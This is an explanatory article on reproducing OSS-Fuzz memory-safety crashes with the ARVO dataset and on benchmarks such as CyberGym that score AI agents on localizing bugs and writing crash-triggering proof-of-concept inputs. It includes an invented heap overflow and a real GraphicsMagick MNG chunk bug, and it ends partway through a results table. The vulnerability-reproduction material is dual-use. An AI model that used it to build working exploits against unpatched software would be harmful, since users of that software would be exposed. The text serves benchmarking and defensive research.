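# Reproducible OSS-Fuzz vulnerability datasets as tests of AI root-cause localization

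## What is the root cause of a crash, and why is it hard to find?

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source software by constantly feeding programs generated inputs. It keeps the inputs that cause crashes and reports them to the programs' developers. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt thousands of the old crashes so that they can be reproduced on demand, and other researchers have turned such crashes into tests for AI systems. These tests involve an old difficulty in debugging, which is that a crash shows where a program stopped, but the mistake behind it is often elsewhere in the code.

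### Fuzzing, sanitizers and the crash report

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, describes the usual loop. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool of samples, alters it slightly, for example by flipping a bit, and runs the program on the result. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports that input. If the program doesn't fail but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and later alters it in turn, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the program. To connect the fuzzer to a library, developers write a fuzz target, a small function that takes an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to the library.

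Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes an early success in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found a memory error a few hours after the source change, alerted the maintainer and confirmed his fix, all in one day. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one of the benchmarks that use the OSS-Fuzz archive, counts more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since the launch.

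Most of the bugs in these benchmarks are memory errors in C and C++, languages in which the programmer has to manage memory. A program that writes past the end of a block of memory may keep running as if nothing had happened. To catch such errors, the compiler can add a set of checks, called a sanitizer, that stop the program with a report when it misuses memory. AddressSanitizer, the first one OSS-Fuzz used, marks the bytes around each block as off limits, along with any blocks the program has released. According to the *AddressSanitizer* manual from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool, the checks typically halve a program's speed, stop it at the first error and do not raise false alarms.

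The sanitizer's report gives the type of error and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when the program crashed, innermost first. Each entry in the list is called a frame. The crash site is the place where the sanitizer stopped the program, and the input that caused the crash is called a proof of concept, or PoC. A PoC in this sense only has to cause the crash and doesn't need to be a working attack.

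### An invented example

The following program, file and report are invented. In this file format, each file starts with a header that declares how many entries follow, and each entry takes 4 bytes. The fuzzer produced a file whose header declares 16 entries, so the program needs a 64-byte table.

```
 1  uint32_t *alloc_table(uint32_t count) {
 2      return malloc(count);
 3  }
 4
 5  void fill_table(uint32_t *table, uint32_t count, reader *in) {
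 6      for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
 7          table[i] = read_entry(in);
 8  }
 9
10  void load_table(reader *in) {
11      uint32_t count = read_count(in);
12      uint32_t *table = alloc_table(count);
13      fill_table(table, count, in);
14  }
```

On line 2, `alloc_table` requests 16 bytes, one per entry, when it should request 16 × 4 = 64. Nothing fails at this point, because a request for 16 bytes is perfectly legal. The function returns, and `load_table` calls `fill_table`, which starts writing entries. Four of them fit, in bytes 0 to 15. The fifth belongs in bytes 16 to 19, which lie outside the block, and AddressSanitizer stops the program there. With the machine addresses trimmed, its report would look roughly like this:

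```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 4
    #0 in fill_table   table.c:7
    #1 in load_table   table.c:13
    #2 in fuzz_target  fuzz.c:5
address is located 0 bytes after 16-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in alloc_table  table.c:2
    #2 in load_table   table.c:12
    #3 in fuzz_target  fuzz.c:5
```

The crash site is line 7, in `fill_table`, but that function does what the file format requires when it writes 16 entries into a table that should hold 16. Stopping the loop after four entries would prevent the crash but lose the other twelve. Changing line 2 to `malloc(count * 4)` fixes the crash and keeps the data, so line 2 is the root cause, the defect that made the crash possible. Localization means naming the file, function or lines that contain the root cause. Benchmarks usually take their reference answer from the fix commit,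 the recorded code change that stops the PoC from crashing the program.

`alloc_table` does not appear in the upper stack trace because it had already returned when the program crashed. *Static Exploration of Taint-Style Vulnerabilities Found by Fuzzing* (2017) describes how, in general, a memory failure can surface long after the faulty instructions have dropped off the active stack.

The lower trace does list `alloc_table`, since AddressSanitizer records where the program allocated each block. That is a strong hint, and anyone who scores a person or a machine on localization should keep in mind that some reports nearly contain the answer. But nothing in the report marks 16 bytes as the wrong size; a reader has to know that an entry takes 4 bytes. A small change to the program would also remove the hint. If a separate function, `table_size`, did the faulty arithmetic and returned 16 before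 `load_table` asked for the memory, neither trace would include the function with the defect.

*AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020), a study of automated root-cause analysis, traces a similar real bug in readelf, a tool that prints the contents of program files. A corrupted file gave a size of 1 for a section that was really larger. readelf divided that size by 16, got 0, and passed the result to its memory-allocating routine, which allocates one byte when asked for zero. readelf then wrote a whole data structure into that single byte. Without AddressSanitizer, the program kept running because the stray write hit nothing important. The developers' fix checks that the allocated memory is large enough for the structure.

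### How far the cause lies from the crash

In a buffer overflow, the gap runs from the wrong size or index to the out-of-bounds access. This gap can be a single line. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) uses a loop that reads five items from a four-item buffer, and the faulty loop condition is directly above the read that crashes. When the mistake is in the size, as in the invented example, the gap lasts until the program first accesses memory outside the block.

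In a use-after-free, a program allocates a block of memory, frees it, and later uses it through a leftover pointer. AddressSanitizer prints a stack trace for each of these events. The program can run any amount of code between the free and the use, and the defect may not be in any of the three lines. Blazytko and colleagues describe a case in the Lua interpreter where a function that joins two variables frees one of them before redirecting the reference to the other. If the caller passes the same variable twice, the function frees it and then uses it. The root cause was a missing check that the two variables differ, which in this case belonged only a few lines from the crash.

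Uninitialized reads give a developer the least information about the root cause. The program reads memory that it never filled in, so the defect is an omission and there may be no faulty instruction to find. A separate tool, MemorySanitizer, catches these errors, but according to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* manual, it reports them only when the program uses the value in certain ways, such as to decide a branch, as a pointer or as a function argument. The program can copy the value many times before then, and in its basic mode the tool reports only the point of use. An optional mode also reports where the memory came from and each place the program stored the value along the way, but it slows the program by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.

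Those are tendencies, and bugs of the same class vary enormously. Blazytko and colleagues counted the machine instructions that ran between the location of the developers' fix and the crash. Their tool, AURORA, alters one crashing input to get many similar ones, compares the runs that crash with those that do not, and ranks the places where they differ. The last column gives the number of source lines an analyst working down that ranking would read before reaching the fix.

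| Program | Kind of bug | Average instructions from fix to crash | Average instructions in the whole run | Lines read before reaching the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleuthkit | use-after-free | 197 | 25,780 | 2 |
| NASM | use-after-free | 184,036 | 2,885,104 | 1 |
| tcpdump | buffer overflow | 2,263 | 103,655 | 1 |
| screen | buffer overflow | 127,459 | 397,595 | 16 |
| Python | buffer overflow | 743,216 | 34,914,300 | 28 |
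| Python | type confusion | 498 | 46,112,224 | 141 |

The gap between root cause and crash differs by a factor of more than 900 between the two use-after-free bugs. For NASM, the team chose a plausible place for the fix because the developers had not yet supplied one. The team measured programs without sanitizers, which can stop a run earlier and so shorten the gap. It therefore left out bugs that show up only under a sanitizer, including all three of its uninitialized reads, so there is no comparable figure for those reads.

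Instruction counts can also overstate or understate how hard a root cause is to find. In *FirmRCA* (2024), a study of crashes in the firmware of embedded devices, one crash came 42,177 instructions after its cause because a single copy operation had an extremely large length. A person reading the source would see that operation as one line. The Python bug in the last row of the table is a type confusion, which means that code treats an object of one type as if it were another. The crash followed within about 500 instructions, yet AURORA's ranking put 140 other lines ahead of the fix.

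A bug can be hard to diagnose even when its root cause is close to the crash, as a type confusion in mruby, a Ruby interpreter, shows. The proof-of-concept input redefines an error type as a text string and then provokes that error. The interpreter builds a string, handles it as an error object, uses the string's length as a memory address, and crashes. Working backward from the bad address leads to the code that created the string, which is correct. The root cause is a missing type check elsewhere, which took an expert several days to find.

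### What a person decides about a crash

Security engineers use the word triage for deciding what to do with each crash report, which starts with checking whether the crash is real. ClusterFuzz, the software behind OSS-Fuzz, reruns inputs to see whether they crash the program every time. It mostly ignores those that don't, but still files a report when an unreliable crash keeps appearing. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 percent of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs as unreliable in this sense, and developers had left 86 percent of those unfixed, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Even when a crash is reliable, the library at the end of its stack trace may not contain the bug. In its OSS-Fuzz *FAQ*, Google asks developers to work out whether the library has a bug or their own project called it incorrectly.

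The person also has to know whether the crash is a duplicate, meaning that it shares a root cause with another crash. If the invented program had a second function that wrote to the undersized table, some inputs would crash there, with a different stack trace but the same faulty line 2. ClusterFuzz looks for duplicates by comparing a signature derived from the stack trace, called the crash state in Google's *Glossary*. Blazytko and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, report that common grouping methods of this kind split single bugs into far too many groups and also put different bugs in the same group. These errors are to be expected, because the stack trace is a poor guide to the root cause.

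Finding the defect is still mostly manual work, and its location alone may not be enough to act on. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KernelRCA*, a study of memory corruption in the Linux kernel, that existing tools give analysts isolated facts and leave them to reconstruct how the program got from the cause to the crash. Their system shows the whole chain, including the function calls and data that link each step, and in their user study it significantly helped people understand and fix bugs.

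ClusterFuzz makes a first guess at a bug's severity from the type of crash. Taylor (2019) writes in *Episode 9* of a series for Chrome developers that a use-after-free in the browser rates as high severity, or critical if it occurs in the main process, where no sandbox limits the damage. According to OSS-Fuzz's *Bug fixing guidance*, however, true severity depends on the project's threat model, meaning who might attack the software and how. Crash types indicate severity only roughly. Ding and Le Goues put 52 percent of the bugs they studied in classes that mainly make a program stop or hang, and 2 percent in the class of overflowing writes, which can let an attacker run code. Establishing whether a particular bug is exploitable in this way takes separate work.

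### Agents and the decisions that benchmarks leave to them

In the benchmarks, a language-model agent does part of this work. An agent is a model, such as Claude or GPT-5, that pursues a task by repeatedly taking actions and reading the results. The software around the model, called a scaffold, runs this loop, gives the model tools for searching code and running commands, and keeps a record of what it has tried. In CyberGym, for instance, an agent submits a PoC, reads the program's output and then submits an improved one.

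Benchmark builders settle some triage decisions before an agent starts. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues confirmed that each crash was real by rerunning the original PoC on the program before and after the fix, and they removed likely duplicates by comparing fix commits and stack traces. They also automated the grading with a differential test, in which a PoC succeeds if it crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it. This leaves the agent to find the defect. A benchmark may require the location itself, or only a PoC or a repair, which is easier to produce once the agent has found the defect. Severity does not affect CyberGym's score.

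## How are old OSS-Fuzz crashes rebuilt and matched to their fixes?

An entry in the OSS-Fuzz issue tracker lists the PoC, the fuzz target, the sanitizer and a range of commits in which the crash stopped. A benchmark also needs a copy of the program that still crashes, a copy that no longer does, and the fix commit that separates the two. ARVO (Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities) supplies all three. Its reproducer rebuilds a program as it stood on the day of the crash, and its fix locator searches the project's history for the commit that stopped the crash. Mei and colleagues described a first version in a 2024 preprint, with 5,651 of 8,934 crashes rebuilt. They then redid the whole dataset for the version that appeared at IEEE EuroS&P, a security conference, in July 2026.

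### Why old builds fail

OSS-Fuzz builds each project inside a Docker container, an isolated copy of a small Linux system. The project's developers supply a Dockerfile that sets up the container and downloads the source code, the libraries it depends on and any tools. They also supply a script, `build.sh`, that then compiles the fuzz targets.

Many Dockerfiles download the newest version of a library rather than a specified one. Running a 2019 Dockerfile today therefore combines 2019 source code with current libraries, whose functions and build commands have since changed, so compilation can fail. Failure is more likely in projects that use more libraries. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, relies on 15 components, and compiling the video tool ffmpeg requires more than a dozen.

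Download links also stop working. PCRE, a library for matching text patterns, moved from an FTP server to GitHub in 2021, which broke build scripts that used the old address. Mei and colleagues found this problem most often in projects from 2017 to 2019, when many developers were moving their code from Subversion, an older version-control system, to Git.

Old build scripts often download files partway through compilation instead of beforehand, so a small edit meant to correct a version or an address can break a later step. One failure can also hide another. *RELAY* (Nourry and Higo, 2026), a study of restoring old OSS-Fuzz builds, gives the example of a failed source download that hides a dependency error until the download is repaired.

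OSS-Fuzz's official tool for rebuilding old versions checks out the project's old commit outside the container and inserts that source code just before compilation. This discards any preparation the Dockerfile did on the source code and leaves every dependency at its current version. When Mei and colleagues tried the tool on 100 randomly chosen crashes, it reproduced 37.

### How ARVO rebuilds a program

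ARVO leaves the developers' build as it is and changes only the commands that download something. It looks through the Dockerfile for the command that fetches a given repository and adds a line directly after it that sets the fresh copy back to the required commit. In a simplified, invented case:

```
RUN git clone $LIBTABLE_REPO libtable      # the developers' line
RUN git -C libtable checkout 4f1c2a9       # the line ARVO adds
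```

Every later step then runs as the developers intended, but on the older files.

ARVO checks out both the main project and its dependencies at the commits recorded in `srcmap.json`, a file that OSS-Fuzz stores with each build. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of continuous fuzzing, the file gives the repository and commit hash of the project and its dependencies. When a recorded commit no longer exists, for instance because developers rewrote their project's history, ARVO uses the closest commit before the date of the crash report. It also starts from the base image that OSS-Fuzz was using at the time, a container with the compiler and system tools.

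When a download is no longer available, ARVO finds the failed request in the build log and determines whether the missing file is needed to compile the fuzz target. If it isn't, as with sample inputs for fuzzing or a tool that generates documentation, ARVO edits the command so that its failure doesn't stop the build. If the file is essential, such as a library's source code, a person has to find a working address, which ARVO stores as a rule and applies to every project with the same dead link. Mei and colleagues needed rules for only 53 missing resources over eight years, which they estimated took a few hours of work per season. In the 2024 preprint, they attributed 1,568 additional rebuilt crashes to such replacements.

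Once both versions compile, ARVO runs the PoC on each and keeps the crash only if the two runs pass the differential test that CyberGym also uses. It then saves each version as a Docker image, for a total of 12,276 images covering 6,138 crashes. A user can run the PoC with one command and recompile edited source code with another. ARVO does not check that the type and address of the new crash match those in the original report, so a rebuilt program could in principle crash on the same PoC for a different reason.

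### How much each remedy contributes

On the same 100 crashes where the official tool reproduced 37, ARVO reproduced 81. The difference is greatest in projects with many components.

| Components in the project | Crashes reproduced by the official tool | Crashes reproduced by ARVO |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 of 47 | 41 of 47 |
| Two to four | 10 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Five to ten | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
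| More than ten | 0 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| All projects | 37 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

In projects with five or more components, the official tool reproduced nothing, while ARVO reproduced 21 of 24. ARVO did worst on projects with two to four components, where it failed to reproduce 10 of 29, though the groups are too small to tell much about why.

Mei and colleagues then ran an ablation on the 81 successes, switching off three parts of the system to see what each one adds. The parts were setting dependencies to their old versions, replacing lost resources and using the matching base image.

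| Switched off | Crashes still reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 |
| Lost resources | 54 |
| Base image | 50 |
| Dependency versions | 46 |
| Lost resources and base image | 46 |
| Dependency versions and lost resources | 42 |
| Dependency versions and base image | 37 |
| All three | 34 |

With all three remedies off, ARVO reproduced 34 of the original 100 crashes, slightly fewer than the official tool, so its whole advantage on this sample depends on them. (The paper also gives the 34 as 42 percent, because it divides by the 81 crashes ARVO reproduced with all three on.) Switching off one remedy at a time lost 27, 31 and 35 crashes. These losses add up to 93, but switching off all three lost only 47, so a typical lost crash needed about two of the remedies at once. A tool that fixed only dead links, or only library versions, would therefore have recovered far fewer crashes than ARVO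 lost when that one remedy was switched off.

Every run in the ablation kept ARVO's practice of changing only the download commands, so nobody has measured its separate effect. The dependency remedy may well require it, since that is how ARVO sets the old versions.

In an earlier test for the 2024 preprint, Mei and colleagues tried to reproduce 100 crashes that ARVO could already reproduce, but left the dependencies at their current versions. Of the 41 crashes in projects with no dependencies, 39 still reproduced, compared with only two of the 32 in projects with two or more. A dataset built this way would consist almost entirely of simple programs.

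### From 10,440 records to 6,138 crashes

ARVO draws on issues that OSS-Fuzz has labeled as security bugs, as crashing every time, and as verified to have stopped crashing. OSS-Fuzz assigns the security label automatically based on the crash. Mei and colleagues began with 10,440 records and discarded those whose crash or fix turned out to be false, which left 8,921 issues. ARVO rebuilt 6,138 of them, across 311 projects, and located a fix for each. The ten largest projects account for about 36 percent of the dataset.

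The 6,138 crashes are 69 percent of the 8,921, well below the 81 percent in the random sample. Most of the difference comes from unfinished work. Google moved OSS-Fuzz to a new issue tracker, which forced the team to rebuild the whole dataset. Some projects, such as LibreOffice, take hours to compile, and the search for a fix compiles them repeatedly. The most recent full rebuild took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores, and some crashes were still unprocessed. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the 69 percent includes only crashes with a located fix. The 81 percent comes from a sample of 100, so it has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way.

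Nourry and Higo later applied the ARVO pipeline to 14,159 cases from a January 2026 snapshot of the tracker, and 9,868 of them (69.7 percent) failed rebuilding or verification. They warn against comparing this much higher failure rate with ARVO's published one, because their sample deliberately included every available case in languages such as Rust, Go and Python, which ARVO was not designed for, and because some failures came from their own infrastructure. Of 2,451 failed cases that they tried to repair, 286 later built without any repair.

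The study recovered 755 builds, with or without a repair. The old PoC reproduced the crash in 392 of them, or 52 percent, and only 332 of those also ran cleanly at the fixed version. Any dataset that counts successful builds as reproduced bugs will therefore overstate its size. The study also confirmed that a few causes explain many build failures. For example, one rule, which redirects requests for archives that the mapping library GDAL can no longer download, helped restore 67 builds.

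ARVO's saved images avoid much of this decay because they already hold the compiled programs, so a user can still run a PoC after the original links have stopped working. New crashes don't have this protection until somebody rebuilds them. Mei and colleagues argue that OSS-Fuzz should store the full build environment when it finds a bug, which would make ARVO unnecessary.

Google has accepted ARVO's reproducer into the OSS-Fuzz code. In the pull request that began the process, *ARVO reproducer for OSS-Fuzz Merging* (n132, 2025), the OSS-Fuzz reviewer Oliver Chang asked for workarounds written for single projects to be moved into one file. ARVO's general remedies were evidently not enough for some projects. Chang added the code to a directory for experimental contributions on 24 October 2025. OSS-Fuzz does not yet include ARVO's fix locator.

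### Searching for the fix commit

ClusterFuzz reruns each PoC on the latest build once a day, according to Google's *Fixing a bug*. When the program stops crashing, ClusterFuzz marks the bug as fixed and links to a range of commits that should contain the fix. The range can be wide. In one ImageMagick case, the maintainers repaired the bug a day after the report, but 14 commits touching 83 files lay between the crashing version and the version that OSS-Fuzz verified as fixed. The verified commit only updated a text file, the ChangeLog.

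ARVO narrows the range by bisection. It builds the middle commit and runs the PoC. If the program crashes, the fix must come later, and if it doesn't, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. Each test halves the remaining range, so 14 commits take about four builds. The method assumes that once the crash stops, it does not return. If a crash disappears, returns and disappears again, bisection can stop at the wrong change.

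Each of these builds needs compatible dependencies, which are harder to find than in the first rebuild because OSS-Fuzz recorded dependency versions only for its own builds, not for every commit in between. For each commit of the main project, ARVO uses the most recent version of each dependency as of that commit's date. If a build still fails, ARVO tries a neighboring commit. If many builds fail, it switches from bisection to testing commits one by one, which takes much longer and may leave a range of possible fixes instead of one.

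Long gaps in the daily builds also widen the starting range. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty*, report that around 20 percent of OSS-Fuzz projects have failing builds. While a project's build is broken, OSS-Fuzz has no new version to test the PoC on, so every commit from that period becomes a candidate.

When it works, bisection can be precise. A fuzzer found that Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer, had a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. Google's own records attributed the fix to a commit that added 324 lines to a file unrelated to the crash. Mei and colleagues found that ARVO instead identified a commit that added one line and removed two in the function that had allocated the block. This commit replaced a table that freed its entries automatically with one that did not.

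The 2024 preprint also describes two cases where ARVO identified a worse fix than Google did. In the first, the bug was in qtbase, a separate project bundled with the application toolkit Qt5. Google's records named the qtbase commit that repaired the bug, while ARVO named the later Qt5 commit that updated the bundled copy. That update stopped the crash but does not show what was wrong. In the second, the fuzzer found a bug on mruby's main branch, but ARVO picked a repair on the stable branch because it had gathered candidate commits by date, which picks up commits from other branches. In the 2026 paper, Mei and colleagues report a case like the Qt5 one in which ARVO searched the bundled project and found the actual repair, while Google's records listed only the update.

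### How often is the fix commit correct?

Mei and colleagues measured ARVO's accuracy by comparing it with OSS-Fuzz-OSV, Google's list of fix commits for OSS-Fuzz bugs. Google reproduces each crash soon after the report, while the build still works, then finds the fix by bisection, in some cases with information from the project's maintainers. The two datasets share 2,219 crashes. The team split these by whether both datasets listed the same fix, then checked 100 random cases from each group by hand.

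| Do the two sources agree on the fix? | Share of the 2,219 crashes | ARVO correct | OSS-Fuzz-OSV correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 66.61% | 97% | 97% |
| Partly | 12.48% | 93% | 93% |
| No | 20.91% | 63% | 32% |

In most partial agreements, one commit made the repair on a side branch and another merged that branch. ARVO's overall accuracy is the average of its three rates, weighted by the size of each group:

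0.6661 × 0.97 + 0.1248 × 0.93 + 0.2091 × 0.63 = 0.646 + 0.116 + 0.132 = 0.894

The same calculation for OSS-Fuzz-OSV gives 82.9 percent. Most of the errors occur where the two sources disagree. In 100 checked cases of disagreement, only ARVO was correct in 46, only OSS-Fuzz-OSV in 15, both in 17 and neither in 22. Both can be correct while naming different commits because developers sometimes fix a bug in several steps.

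The 89.4 percent has a sampling error of about three points either way. The paper counts seven wrong fixes in the two groups with full or partial agreement, but rates of 97 and 93 percent imply ten. The difference hardly affects the total.

A larger problem is that the crashes the team could check came from simpler projects. The 2,219 shared crashes come from projects with 0.83 dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 for the whole ARVO dataset. The other 3,919 crashes, nearly two-thirds of the dataset, therefore average close to six dependencies. Nobody has measured ARVO's accuracy on those, so the 89.4 percent is a good estimate only for simple projects. Accuracy is probably lower on the rest, partly because more builds fail in complicated projects, so the search more often ends in a range of commits. ARVO also estimates dependency versions from dates, so a crash might vanish between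 two neighboring commits only because ARVO switched to a newer library, and ARVO would then identify the wrong commit as the fix.

An error rate of about one in ten matters to any benchmark that scores localization against these commits, because an agent that finds the true defect would be marked wrong wherever the reference commit is wrong. The correct fix commits are small enough to serve as answers. The median fix adds six lines and removes two, and 63 percent of fixes change a single file. Slightly over half of all fixes edit a function that appears in the sanitizer's stack trace.

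### When the crash stops but the bug remains

The fix locator finds the first commit after which a particular input no longer crashes the program, but that commit may not fix the bug. Suppose the developers of the invented table program changed its fuzz target to reject any file that declares more than ten entries. The PoC, which declares 16, would stop crashing the program, and bisection would identify this change as the fix. Line 2 would still request too little memory, and a file with five entries would still overflow the table. Mei and colleagues attribute ARVO's remaining errors mainly to changes like this, which stop a crash without fixing the bug. All the wrong fixes they found where ARVO and OSS-Fuzz-OSV agreed were changes to fuzz targets or compilation settings.

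Another of their experiments suggests how easily a PoC can stop working. They tried to put 177 old bugs back into a single version of ghostpdl, the code behind the document interpreter Ghostscript, by undoing the fixes. Of these, 27 fixes could not be undone cleanly, and 45 bugs crashed the program as before. In 63 cases, a different bug stopped the program before it reached the intended one. In the remaining 42, they undid the fix but the PoC no longer triggered the bug. Some of those 42 bugs may not have truly returned, since the surrounding code had changed. Even so, a PoC that no longer crashes a program is weak evidence that the program is safe, especially when other code has changed since the PoC was found.

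OSS-Fuzz's own verification has the same weakness, and some of its records are wrong. The clearest example is issue 42486945, a heap buffer overflow in libheif, a library for reading HEIF images. OSS-Fuzz marked the issue as fixed and linked to a commit that only edited the project's README. Mei and colleagues searched forward from that commit and found the real fix, which a developer had made in April 2022, nearly two years later. The code copied two bytes of transparency data per pixel for every image, although only high-dynamic-range images need two. For other images it wrote past the end of the memory block, and the fix makes it copy one byte per pixel for them. The developer changed the same function that allocated the overflowed block. The same fix also resolved a second issue, which a different fuzzer had reported.

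A false "fixed" label can put users of the software at risk. According to Google's *Architecture*, a description of how OSS-Fuzz works, an issue becomes public once OSS-Fuzz has verified the fix or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first. The libheif issue would therefore have become public eventually anyway, but developers relying on the label would have thought the bug needed no more work, even though anyone could download an input that triggered it.

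Mei and colleagues found a false crash or fix in about 14.5 percent of their 10,440 starting records. They count 1,518 such records in the introduction and 1,519 in the detailed analysis. The second figure fits the rest of the paper best, since subtracting it from 10,440 leaves exactly the 8,921 issues they went on to use. Their ethics statement also mentions 2,381 "potential" false positives reported to OSS-Fuzz. This is presumably a wider count of suspected cases, but the paper does not explain it.

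When ARVO failed, the team downloaded the programs that OSS-Fuzz had compiled and archived at the time and ran the recorded PoCs on them. To rule out errors in ARVO's own builds, it counted a record as false only if these original programs also behaved differently from the record. In the 2024 preprint, Mei and colleagues had applied this check to 1,000 cases where ARVO could not confirm the fix, and 572 of the archived "fixed" programs still crashed.

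Some false records describe intermittent crashes, which ARVO drops. In others, as with libheif, the real fix came later than the recorded one, and ARVO can often find it by searching the newer commits. The most serious group has no fix. In more than 300 cases the PoC still crashed the latest version of the project, and the team reported these to OSS-Fuzz. These findings conflict with Chang's assurance to Karimi in a mailing-list thread, *validitiy of reporting bugs* (Karimi, 2021), that OSS-Fuzz bugs are "verified to be consistently reproducible". Most are, but at this error rate about one record in seven would be false in a benchmark that copied the records without rerunning them.

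### Duplicates and missing kinds of bug

Of the 6,138 crashes in ARVO, 1,550 share a fix commit with another crash, often because two fuzzers reached the same bug by different routes. Mei and colleagues mark these crashes as related but keep them, because several PoCs for one bug test a repair more strictly. If a patch blocks only one route, the program will still crash on the others. The marking is imprecise because one commit can repair several unrelated bugs. Anyone who uses the dataset to estimate a success rate has to decide whether to count each group of related crashes once or count every crash.

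ARVO needs an input that crashes the program every time. This excludes most race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of operations that run at once. It also excludes logic flaws, such as a program showing one user's files to another, because the program keeps running without triggering a sanitizer. The dataset leaves out unfixed bugs and bugs in languages other than C and C++. Uninitialized reads can also be harder to reproduce. Mei and colleagues warn on the project's page that a problem in MemorySanitizer, which detects these reads, prevents some bugs from reproducing while the operating system is randomizing memory addresses, a common security measure. The dataset is therefore a large collection of repaired, repeatable memory errors, and a score on it is weak evidence of performance on other kinds of vulnerability.

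These limits affected the results when Mei and colleagues adapted ARVO to the Linux kernel. They sampled 144 reports from syzbot, a service that reports kernel bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller, and set aside 44 whose recorded commit was no longer reachable from the main line of kernel development. ARVO reproduced 78 of the other 100. The kernel is easier to build than most OSS-Fuzz projects because it is a single codebase with one build system, and only two of the 100 failed to compile. The other 20 compiled and ran but did not crash within the time limit, typically because the bug was a race condition.

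## What is an agent given in each benchmark, and what must it return?

ARVO lets users replay old crashes but doesn't define a task for an agent. To turn a crash into a test, benchmark builders have to choose how much of its record to show the agent, what the agent must return, and how a program can grade the answer. The more of the record an agent sees, the less of the root cause it has to work out for itself. CyberGym, SEC-bench, CyberGym-E2E and T2L-ARVO differ in these choices.

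### The bug in ReadMNGImage

GraphicsMagick is a program that converts and edits images. One of the formats it reads is MNG, an animated relative of PNG. An MNG file consists of chunks, each with a declared length. A LOOP chunk marks the start of a sequence that should repeat. GraphicsMagick reads a one-byte nesting level from it and then a four-byte repeat count, so the chunk has to contain at least five bytes. The function that does this, `ReadMNGImage`, checked only that the chunk was not empty. In simplified form:

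```
if (chunk type is LOOP) {
    if (length > 0) {                 // after the fix: length >= 5
        level   = first byte of the chunk
        repeats = next four bytes of the chunk
        ...
```

If the chunk is too short, the second read runs past the end of its memory block, and AddressSanitizer reports a heap buffer overflow. The fix changes the condition so that the program skips these reads when the chunk has fewer than five bytes. The crash site and the root cause are a few lines apart in the same function, so the bug is easy to diagnose from the crash report.

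Wang and colleagues published the bug as a worked example from CyberGym. The bug is not in the published lists of the other three benchmarks, so for those the example shows what an agent would receive if it were included.

### CyberGym: a description in, a PoC out

CyberGym contains 1,507 bugs from 188 projects. Of these, 1,368 come from ARVO, and Wang and colleagues collected the other 139 from more recent OSS-Fuzz records, extending the set to April 2025. The programs have a median of 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file. About 30 percent of the crashes are reads past the end of a heap block, and another 19 percent are uses of uninitialized memory.

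Wang and colleagues based each task's bug description on the developer's message for the fix commit. They used GPT-4.1 to discard bugs whose messages lacked sufficient information, such as the bug's approximate location and root cause. They also discarded messages that described several fixes. People checked 300 of the results and found the filter 96 percent precise. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each remaining message as a description, with a median length of 24 words and a maximum of 158.

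This filter excludes tasks that are too vague, but it also means an agent in the main setting is told roughly where the bug is and what causes it. According to the description of the GraphicsMagick bug, `ReadMNGImage` does not check that the LOOP chunk is "at least 5 bytes long". A programmer could write the fix from that sentence. The agent still has to learn how MNG files are laid out, how the fuzz target passes its input to this function, and what kind of file passes every earlier check and triggers the bug. This can be hard. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Mu and colleagues that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. But because the agent only has to reach a known bug, a successful PoC is weak evidence that it could have found the cause from a crash.

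Some descriptions are less specific. In another published example, the description states only that a module called dnie does not properly check the length of uncompressed data. The agent must find where in the module this happens, which requires some localization, but only within a small part of the program. CyberGym's score combines tasks like this with tasks like the GraphicsMagick one.

The benchmark has four levels, and each adds information to the one before.

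| Level | What the agent receives | What it would still have to find out about the GraphicsMagick bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the fix | That the bug exists, where it is and how to trigger it |
| 1 (main task) | Also the description | How to build a file that reaches the faulty check |
| 2 | Also the sanitizer's crash report from the original PoC | The same, but with the line of the bad read in hand |
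| 3 | Also the fix and the source code after it | The same, but with the corrected condition in hand |

Wang and colleagues chose Level 1 as the main task because public vulnerability reports often contain a description but no working PoC. Level 3 corresponds to a situation that attackers exploit, in which a vendor has released a fix but many users have not installed it.

At every level of CyberGym, the agent returns a proof of concept (PoC). It can test drafts on the unfixed program but gets no results from the fixed version. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) notes that the leaderboard guidance now requires each agent to name one final PoC, which alone determines its score.

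### What the differential test gets wrong

CyberGym grades the final PoC with the differential test, so the PoC must crash the program before the fix but not after it. Under Ding and Wu's version of the rule, a run that times out counts as not crashing, so a PoC that makes the fixed program hang can pass.

Wang and colleagues write that a pass means the PoC reproduces the vulnerability the fix addresses. But the rule does not compare the new crash with the original one, so the claim holds only if that bug is the only difference between the two versions of the program.

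Ding and Wu tested the claim on a complete Level 1 run of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They checked whether each final PoC that crashed the old version had triggered the same bug as the original crash. They counted a passing PoC as triggering the same bug if it produced the same type of error, with the same first three functions in the stack trace. A second model, deepseek-flash, judged nearly all the others by comparing the crash reports and tracing the errors through the source code.

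| Result of the differential test | Original bug | A different bug | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass: only the old version crashed | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
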